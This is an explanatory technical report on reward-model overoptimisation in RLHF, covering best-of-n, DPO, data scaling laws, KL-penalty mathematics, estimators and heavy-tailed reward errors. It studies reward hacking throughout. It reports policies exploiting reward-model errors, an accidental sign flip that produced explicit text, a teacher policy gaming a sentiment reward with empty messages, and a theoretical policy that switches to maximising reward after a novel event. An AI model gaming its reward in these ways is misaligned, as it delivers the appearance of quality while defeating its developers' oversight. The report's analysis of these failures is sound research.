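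Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy because it only picks among responses that this policy already writes. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of that growth may have nothing to do with reward. If a policy learned to open every answer with a greeting that the reference policy used once in 1,000 answers, the divergence would rise by 6.9 nats, perhaps with no effect on either score. A small, well-aimed change, however, can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence.

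The proxy score is a fairer scale for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because both methods optimise it directly. The two gold-score curves look much more alike when plotted against it. Reinforcement learning has the larger gap between proxy and gold at first, then peaks at a higher gold score. The human-judged experiment on summaries gave a broadly similar result. At the same average reward, labellers rated PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally, although the PPO policy was further from the supervised model.

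A divergence found to be safe for one method therefore can't be assumed safe for another. Even within reinforcement learning, a change in training settings could alter how much of the divergence comes from changes unrelated to reward. Gao and colleagues' test of an explicit KL penalty is relevant here, but it belongs with the discussion of what such penalties can guarantee.

### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

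Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) scores a response as β × log(policy's probability / reference policy's probability) and trains the policy so that these scores fit the annotators' choices under the Bradley-Terry model. The policy is in effect its own reward model, and it trains on a fixed set of comparisons without generating new responses. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, use the same score with different loss functions.

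In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with these methods, even though no frozen reward model scores unfamiliar text during training. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using all three methods and seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

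Runs with a small β, which moved furthest from the reference policy, often did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model moved furthest and declined almost at once, while the largest was less prone to decline and showed little or no decline with IPO. This fits Gao and colleagues' result for larger reward models, but here the policy and the reward model are the same network, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of their sizes.

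The reinforcement learning law also fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B equal probability, one annotator prefers A, another prefers B, and C is not in the data. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for A and B, and it is lowest when those probabilities are equal. A policy that writes A and B half the time each minimizes the loss, but so does one that almost always writes C and gives A and B the same tiny probability.

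Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible responses, so many policies can fit the comparisons equally well, including some that mostly produce responses nobody has judged. In a small artificial problem with a single training comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Among language models of the same size, how well a policy fit the data, measured by how accurately its own scores ranked the pairs, had no visible relationship with its win rate.

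### How much a given amount of data can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence the policy may have from its starting point, the attainable gain in true quality grows roughly as

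√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. More divergence doesn't help without enough comparisons to guide it, nor do more comparisons if the policy isn't allowed to move far enough to use them.

The law comes from a simplified model. Each possible response has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy chooses without any knowledge of quality, so its choices are average. The trained policy sees the results of M comparisons and then chooses. Its gain, Δ, is the expected quality of its choice minus the average, and Aouad and colleagues prove that

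Δ ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof bounds the gain twice, first by the divergence and then by the data.

For the divergence, the tool is a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the trained policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the starting policy. Let f be t times the chosen response's quality above average, where t is any positive number. Under the starting policy this quality is normally distributed, so the average of exp(f) is at most exp(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes

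t × Δ ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

This half of the proof helps explain why the square root of the divergence was the right axis for Gao and colleagues' curves. The bound is also close to tight. With normally distributed quality and a perfect reward model, best-of-1,000 sampling improves quality by 3.24 standard deviations at a divergence of 5.9 nats, where the bound is 3.44.

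The bound from the data uses the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The policy has no information about the others, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Its gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of Z, where Z is how far the best compared response that suits the prompt is above average quality, or zero if none is above average. On average, at most 2pM compared responses suit the prompt.

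The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t × quality above average) over those responses. The average of this sum is at most 2pM × exp(t²σ²/2), so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms, and using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, gives

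t × Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2

This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both bounds hold, so Δ is at most the smaller of the two.

Suppose that σ is 1, p is 0.01 and there are 100,000 comparisons. The data then limit the gain to at most 3.9, and a divergence budget of 2 nats limits it to at most 2. The lower limit applies, so more comparisons would raise it only if the budget were above 7.6 nats. Increasing the budget past that point would not raise the limit further with the same data.

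Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the upper bound. They take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair and choose the best suitable response that the budget allows. When both the budget and the data are large, this method comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound. The same rate holds when the labels are noisy, because each response is in many comparisons and the noise averages out.

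The law predicts a plateau, not a fall. In the proof that the limit is attainable, a response's proxy score is its expected quality given the comparisons, so the score is right on average and further optimisation does no harm. The fall in Gao and colleagues' curves requires a reward model with systematic errors. The law is best read as an estimate of how high the peak can be for a given amount of data.

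To test this, the researchers used a public reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. A 4-billion-parameter language model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 comparisons per prompt. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any n.

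For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in √M accounted for 80.3%, and a straight line in M for 57.1%. Logarithmic diminishing returns are therefore well supported. The square root is less certain, because a curve in log M accounted for 99.0%, and the two shapes are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square-root version predicted significantly better for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. When the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the version without the square root fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

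The experiment also departs from the theory, which makes the close fit a little surprising. The gold scores were not normally distributed. More importantly, none of the test responses had appeared in a comparison, so the proxies had to generalise from other prompts, whereas in the theory the score of an uncompared response is a blind guess. The constant p represents this generalisation only loosely. The team also added comparisons by adding prompts, so the gains may partly reflect a greater variety of prompts. They did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. Their second method reweighted sampled responses to approximate the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, and it gave nearly the same fits as best-of-n.

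If the attainable gain follows the √(log M) law, where M is the number of comparisons, adding data raises the peak slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8, so when data is the limit, the attainable gain rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Under the theory's full expression with p = 0.01, the bound would rise by about 80%, and the constant term in the fitted curves would change the percentage again.

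The KL budget has to grow too. The policy would need a KL divergence of about 13.8 nats to make full use of a million comparisons. Best-of-n reaches that only with about 2.7 million responses per prompt. Reinforcement learning can easily move the policy that far, but much of the divergence may come from changes that do not improve quality.

The slow growth applies to comparisons chosen in advance, without information about which responses are good. Developers can instead collect new comparisons on responses from an improved policy, a case the theorem does not cover.

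## The KL penalty: what it computes and how it is implemented

In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, KL divergence only measured how far the policy had moved. A KL penalty makes the same quantity part of the training objective, so a change to the policy pays off only if it raises the proxy score by more than the penalty. For a policy q, a reference policy p and a proxy score r(y), training maximises

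J(q) = average of r(y) over responses from q − β × KL(q, p)

The coefficient β is a price in points of score per nat. At β = 0.1, a divergence of 10 nats costs one point.

### Where the penalty came from

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) traces the KL penalty to control theory and credits its first use on sequence models to Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who used it in 2017 to preserve what a model had learned in pretraining while training it on a task-specific reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues combined the penalty with a reward model learned from human comparisons in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to summarise articles and to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style.

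Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to encourage varied output and to keep the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In the story tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because annotators judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, a policy trained for positive sentiment wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

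A coding error during the project showed what the penalty does by itself. The error reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still pulled the policy towards natural language. Annotators had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text even when the opening was innocent.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* used the penalty again in 2020, and Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still include it in 2026. Some developers of reasoning models leave it out, partly because it requires keeping a second model in memory during training.

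### The optimal policy

The objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, define

q\*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × log(q\*(y)/p(y)) + β × log Z

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

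J(q) = β × log Z − β × KL(q, q\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals q\*, so q\* is the unique optimum. DPO's score also comes from the rearranged formula for r(y), but it drops the term β × log Z because that term is the same for every response to a prompt.

Under the optimal policy, the odds of one response over another equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(score gap/β). Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving β. A value of β means little without the scale of the scores, which is one reason to normalise them. Ziegler and colleagues set the scores' mean to 0 and variance to 1 on the starting model's responses.

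Computing q\* directly would require a sum over every possible response, so developers approximate it by training, sometimes poorly. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training episodes, their policies still scored well below the optimum at the same divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap.

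### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a dull one, a good one and a bad one that the reward model greatly overrates. Their reference probabilities are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, their proxy scores are 0, 1 and 5, and their true values are 0, 1 and −2.

At β = 2, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 1.65 and 12.2. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.60, 0.64 and 0.12. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.36, gives the optimal policy's probabilities.

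| | Dull | Good | Bad | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| β = 5 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| β = 2 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| β = 1 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 1.55 | 2.70 | −0.61 |

As β decreases, the average true value rises slightly and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The true value peaks at 0.383 when β is about 5.7, barely above the reference policy's 0.37. A policy that always wrote the good response would reach 1, but no value of β produces that policy. The bad response scores 4 points more than the good one, so its odds relative to the good one increase by a factor of exp(4/β), which is smaller for larger β but always above 1.

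At β = 2, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.15 nats, less than best-of-2 sampling usually produces, but the policy is already worse than the reference. These numbers are deliberately extreme, since real reward models seldom overrate 1% of ordinary responses this badly.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The formula for q\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and then normalises. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior. Training with the penalty then amounts to variational inference, a standard technique that adjusts a model to bring it as close as possible to a posterior too complicated to compute. The mathematics is older than RLHF,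 and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the same proof justifies variational inference in general.

In this reading, β sets how much weight the evidence gets. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 squares exp(r/β), which is like counting the same evidence twice. A large β leaves the posterior close to the prior.

Korbak and colleagues use this view to explain why the penalty is needed even with a perfect reward model. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Such a chatbot could give one fixed reply to each prompt and maximise the reward, but it would no longer be a useful model of varied language. The penalty keeps some probability on every response the reference policy could write.

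They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that maximising reward without a divergence term makes the output degenerate, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. The argument is fair for fluency and diversity, but it does little to address a faulty reward model. If the scores are wrong, the posterior is wrong, and approximating it more closely makes the policy worse. In the three-response example at β = 1, the evidence for the bad response is exp(5), about 148, which outweighs its prior of 1%.

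The separation is still useful for diagnosis, because a policy can fail when the target distribution is bad or when training has not reached it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### Computing the penalty token by token

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so log(q(y)/p(y)) is the sum of per-token log-ratios. To compute them, the training code samples a response from the policy, runs both models over the finished text, and subtracts p's log-probability from q's for each token.

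Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 under the policy and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 under the reference policy. The log-ratios are 1.39, 0 and −0.69, which add up to 0.69. With β = 0.1 and a proxy score of 2, the token rewards are −0.139, 0 and 0.069 + 2, for a total of 1.93. The code normally adds the proxy score at the last token because the reward model scores only finished text.

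The third token earned a small bonus because the policy made it less likely than the reference policy did. A single log-ratio can be negative even though KL divergence cannot. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) reports that AlpacaFarm, a public RLHF codebase, sets negative values to zero. This reduces the noise but biases the estimate. In the earlier example with two responses, where training raised the probability of A from 50% to 90%, setting negative values to zero would raise the average from the true 0.37 nats to 0.53.

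Other implementations clip the log-ratio to between −τ and τ. Tang and colleagues show that raising τ loosens their bound on the sampling error, while lowering it changes the objective in a way that more samples cannot correct.

### Three estimators of the divergence

In practice there are too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes three estimators. In their formulas, w is the reference policy's probability for a sampled response or token, divided by the trained policy's probability for it. The table applies the formulas to the two-response example with A and B.

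| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = −log w | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| k2 = ½ × (log w)² | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| k3 = w − 1 − log w | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The first, k1, is the plain log-ratio, which is right on average but noisy. The second, k2, is never negative and is nearly right when the two policies are close, but here it is too low by almost a quarter.

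The third estimator, k3, adds w − 1 to k1. The average of w over the policy's samples is the sum of q(y) × p(y)/q(y), which is 1, so the added term averages zero and the estimate stays unbiased. k3 is also never negative, because log w is at most w − 1.

Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. With a true divergence of 0.5, it was 2 times for k1, 1.73 for k2 and 1.7 for k3, and k2 had a bias of 25%. The advantage of k3 over k1 shrinks as the divergence grows. In the table, k3 has no advantage because B is rare and has a large k3 value. If the policy wrote A only 55% of the time, the standard deviation would be about 0.1 for k1 and less than 0.001 for k3.

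### When a good estimate gives the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the penalty, and differentiating an unbiased estimate of the penalty may not give an unbiased estimate of the gradient. This is because KL divergence is an average over responses sampled from the policy, so changing the weights changes both the value computed for each response and how often the policy produces it.

Training code can apply the penalty in the reward or in the loss, and each choice captures only one of these effects. When the penalty is in the reward, the code subtracts the estimate as a fixed number, and the reinforcement learning algorithm then makes heavily penalised responses rarer. When it is in the loss, the code differentiates the estimate directly and so ignores the change in how often each response appears.

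Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, analysed the gradients these estimators give when used in the loss. Differentiating k1 gives a gradient that averages exactly zero, because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient, although k2 is the biased estimator. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of KL(p, q), the divergence with the two policies swapped. Shah and colleagues also analysed using the estimators in the reward, where k1 gives the correct gradient and k3 does not.

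The table shows the differences for the example with A and B, assuming the policy has a single adjustable weight, the log-odds of A against B. A positive number means the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy's even split, and a negative number means it pushes the policy further away.

| Policy's probability of A | k1 in the reward (correct) | k1 in the loss | k3 in the loss | k3 in the reward |
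|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | −0.0003 |
| 90% | 0.198 | 0 | 0.400 | −0.202 |
| 99% | 0.045 | 0 | 0.490 | −0.445 |

Putting k3 in the reward has the opposite of the intended effect. When the policy produces A 90% of the time, it rarely produces B, so a working penalty should make B more likely. Subtracting k1 from the reward does this by giving B a bonus of 1.61. Subtracting k3 instead lowers B's reward by 2.39 and A's by only 0.14, which makes B even rarer.

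With k3 in the loss, the penalty pulls the policy in the right direction but with the wrong strength. The swapped divergence grows without limit as the policy's probability for a response that is common under the reference policy approaches zero, while the intended divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats in this example. The gradients of the two divergences are close near the reference policy but differ more than tenfold when the policy puts 99% probability on one response.

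This matters because GRPO popularized k3 in the loss, whereas early RLHF systems mostly put k1 in the reward. Shah and colleagues compared k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss by training two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, and putting k1 in the loss made some runs unstable. The other two combinations trained stably, and k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on other sciences for one model, and 16% and 4% for the other.

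These runs used an answer checker as the reward, so they test whether the penalty works as intended but not whether it protects a learned reward model. It is also unclear how much the choice matters in ordinary training. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on similar problems and found that k3 in the loss and the correct gradient reached about the same reward at the same divergence. They suspect this is because the policy stayed close to the reference policy. When they trained the model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence, the correct gradient reduced the divergence but k3 made little progress.

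Even with k2, differentiating each token's penalty separately in the loss also ignores how that token affects the ones that follow. A harmless opening can lead to text that the reference policy would almost never write. A penalty in the reward can include this effect, because the algorithm can count later penalties against earlier tokens. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, accounting for these later effects reduced the divergence faster.

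All these results assume that the samples come from the current policy. Developers often make several updates on one batch, so later updates use samples from a slightly older policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's penalty then needs a correction it lacks, which is to multiply each sampled term by the current policy's probability for the token divided by the older policy's. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the gradient of k2 also becomes biased on older samples, though usually less than the gradients of k1 and k3.

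Researchers disagree about whether using k3 in the loss is a mistake. Tang and Munos call it a bug whose restraining effect is incidental. Zhang and colleagues treat the different divergences as design choices, each of which can work if the code computes its gradient correctly. Either way, the optimum q\* derived above does not apply to a run that penalises the swapped divergence, so the same β can lead to a different policy.

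### Adjusting β to reach a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a simple controller adjust β during training. The controller computes the relative error

e = (current KL − target KL) / target KL

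and limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2. It then multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 × e.

With a target of 6 nats and a current divergence of 6.6, the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 9 nats the error would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. No single adjustment can change β by more than that, so doubling it takes at least 35 adjustments, and one noisy estimate can't change the penalty abruptly. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment, but kept β fixed for summaries, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

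The controller makes runs comparable, but developers still have to choose the target. In the three-response example, with a target of 1 nat, β would settle at about 1.1 and the average true value at about −0.3. The controller would be working correctly, because it adjusts β based only on divergence, not quality.

### How it differs from PPO's limit on each step

PPO also restrains the policy in a way that is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. It compares the current policy with the one that generated the latest batch of responses. The usual version, clipping, removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by a set fraction, often 20%. Some versions use a KL term for the same purpose. The KL penalty described here compares the policy with a reference policy that normally stays fixed for the whole run.

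GRPO's objective combines clipping against the older policy with a KL penalty against the reference policy. Clipping makes training more stable, because a batch of responses is reliable only for evaluating small changes to the policy that generated it. But clipping does not limit how far the policy can move from the reference over many batches. A token whose probability rose by 20% with every batch would go from 1% to 38% in 20 batches without any step exceeding the clipping limit.

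## What a KL penalty can and cannot guarantee

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, which is meant to limit how wrong the reward model's scores become. Whether it does depends mostly on the reward model's largest errors, including errors on responses that the reference policy almost never writes.

### When errors have light tails

Let E be the reward model's error on a response. Suppose E averages zero over the reference policy's responses and, for every number t, the average of exp(tE) over those responses is at most exp(t²σ²/2). Such an error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, so very large values are about as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

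Under this condition on the reward, Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a limit on how much a policy can gain at a given divergence. The derivation is the one behind the divergence half of Aouad and colleagues' bound, and it works equally well with the error in place of quality. For a policy q, a reference policy p and any positive t, it gives

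t × (average error under q) ≤ KL(q, p) + t²σ²/2

and, with the best choice of t,

average error under q ≤ σ√(2·KL)

With σ = 1 and a divergence of 8 nats, the average error is at most 4. This bound is proportional to the square root of the divergence, so halving the bound requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

True quality is the proxy score minus the error, so this bound guarantees that average true quality has risen if the average proxy score has risen by more than σ√(2·KL). At 8 nats and σ = 1, that threshold is 4 points, so a 5-point rise in the average proxy score means average true quality has risen by at least 1 point.

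The error reaches its limit only if the policy selects for error alone. If quality and error are independent and normal with variance 1, the optimal policy at 8 nats raises both by √8, or about 2.8, and a smaller β raises both further.

This assumption is hard to check. A budget of 8 nats lets the policy always write something that the reference policy writes once in 3,000 attempts. At 18 nats, where OpenAI's final summarisation policy ended in 2020, the policy can always write something that the reference policy writes once in 66 million attempts. A few thousand labelled responses can't show how the reward model scores text that rare.

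Somewhat heavier tails weaken the bound. If the error's tail is closer to exponential, with a scale c, Mroueh's result adds c × KL to the bound. With c = 1, the bound at a KL of 8 nats rises from 4 to 12.

Mroueh also considers a reward model that increasingly overrates responses as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The upper bound on the gain in true quality is then σ√(2·KL) minus a term proportional to a KL divergence, which resembles the best-of-n law that Gao and colleagues fitted. The match is loose because the divergence in the subtracted term is that of the policy that would be optimal for true quality. The subtracted term also follows from the assumption about overrating, so the result describes overoptimisation more than it explains it.

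### When errors have heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the KL penalty guarantees nothing about the error if the scores of the reference policy's responses have a heavy tail. For any chosen score and any positive divergence, some policy has a higher average score and a smaller divergence from the reference policy.

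The proof constructs such a policy by moving a little probability onto extreme scores. If the reward model's error exceeds M with probability M⁻² under the reference policy, errors above one million have a probability of 10⁻¹². The new policy raises that probability to 0.1% and scales down all other probabilities proportionally. The average score rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000. The divergence is 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999), or about 0.02 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.002 points.

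A higher threshold makes the same gain cheaper still. Each row below raises the average score by at least 1,000.

| Errors above | Reference probability | New probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 10% | 1.5 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 100 million | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.001% | 0.0002 |

In the last row, 99.999% of responses come from the same distribution as before, so average true quality has barely changed. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the policy gets an enormous score but its true quality is no higher than the reference policy's.

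This cannot happen when errors have an exponential tail. If errors exceed M with probability exp(−M), moving 1,000/M of the probability past M produces a KL divergence of close to 1,000 nats, however large M is. With a heavy tail, extreme errors are common enough that this divergence shrinks towards zero as M grows. In the heavy-tailed case, the sum Z in the formula for the optimal policy is also infinite for every β, so the formula no longer defines a policy.

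The theorem carries over to language models because a response's score depends only on the finished text, and every reweighting of the reference policy's responses corresponds to some policy. But the theorem shows only that the policies it describes exist. Training may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Clipping the reward to a bounded range rules out the problem, but it can distort tasks whose true rewards are extreme, such as trading stocks.

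Fixing the KL divergence at a target value probably would not help. To exploit the reward model more extremely at the same divergence, a policy must either exploit it less often or write worse ordinary responses. But worse ordinary responses matter less once the average score is already very large.

### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They then used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

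Sampling reveals little about extreme scores, so the team also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 and its KL divergence by 13 nats, which is far less reward per nat than selecting good samples gives.

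These results are consistent with light tails, which is reassuring about the two models, but they don't show that reward models in general have light tails. The measurements cover total scores, which can have light tails even when quality and error both have heavy ones, though Kwa and colleagues think this unlikely. The 16,000 Llama texts also provide little evidence about events rarer than one in 16,000, which a policy can reach with about 10 nats of KL divergence.

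Light tails alone do not rule out overoptimisation either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound, then true quality grows without limit as β falls. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw gold scores fall. The most likely explanation is that error depends on quality, so the responses with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

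Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality. Quality is normally distributed with variance 1. The error has variance 4 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, so average quality ends up no higher than 1 however strict the selection.

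A different penalty can close part of the gap. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. The order-2 divergence is the logarithm of the average squared ratio under the reference policy. If the reference policy also generated the reward model's training responses, this equals 2 log C, where C is the coverage coefficient from Tang and colleagues' bound. The divergence is about 13.8 nats in every row of the table above, so raising the threshold no longer reduces the penalty on the exploit.

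Their guarantee covers tails heavier than exponential but not the M⁻² tail in the example. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that exploited particular tokens, higher-order Rényi penalties kept proxy and gold scores better aligned than a KL penalty did. However, a squared ratio is hard to estimate from samples because a few rare responses can dominate it.

### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

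Gao and colleagues tested the penalty by varying only β, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. All the runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. A larger β made the gold score settle at an earlier point on that curve, much as stopping the run early would have done.

At any given divergence, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no measurable advantage in gold score. A plausible explanation is that the penalty discouraged changes that increased divergence without raising the reward, and that the policy instead diverged in ways that exploited the reward model's errors. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, the team set β to zero in its other experiments.

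The formula for the optimal policy suggests why a KL penalty does not guarantee a better gold score. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that when two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, only their proxy scores determine which is more likely under the optimal policy.

Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's own limit on each update also slowed the growth of the divergence, and this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, though they could not explain the difference. The way developers apply a penalty may matter, since *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that lowering β in stages worked notably better than keeping it fixed.

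Early stopping can still be valuable. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), PPO against an ordinary reward model produced a much better policy with the KL penalty than without it. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' results because it compares finished policies. A run that settles near the peak will end with a better policy than one that continues far past it, even if both follow the same curve. The penalty's benefit then depends on choosing a β that stops the policy near the peak.

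### When the reference policy is an imitation

All these results assume that staying near the reference policy is safe. In practice, the reference policy is a network trained to imitate human-written text, and it gives some probability to things the writers would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable policy can exploit this.

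KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could explain its data and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that describes how the demonstrators behave, there is a slightly longer one that agrees with it until some new event occurs and then switches to maximising the reward. The two fit the data equally well, because the event has never happened. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the longer program keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ of the shorter one's weight. A policy that makes the switch therefore incurs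 a one-time KL penalty of at most about 14 nats and can pursue near-maximal reward from then on.

The number of bits depends on how simple the reward and the event are to describe, not on how safely the demonstrators behaved. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extremely slowly.

The researchers looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a conversation with Mixtral, which served as both the student and the reference policy. A small classifier rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. A constant penalty per token was hard to tune, because it either stopped constraining the policy once the policy found a high-reward strategy or kept it from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a hard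 limit into the policy, which capped its total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1, and the empty messages left room for more replies. Starting this pattern used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none, because Mixtral itself assigns high probability to continuing an established pattern. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

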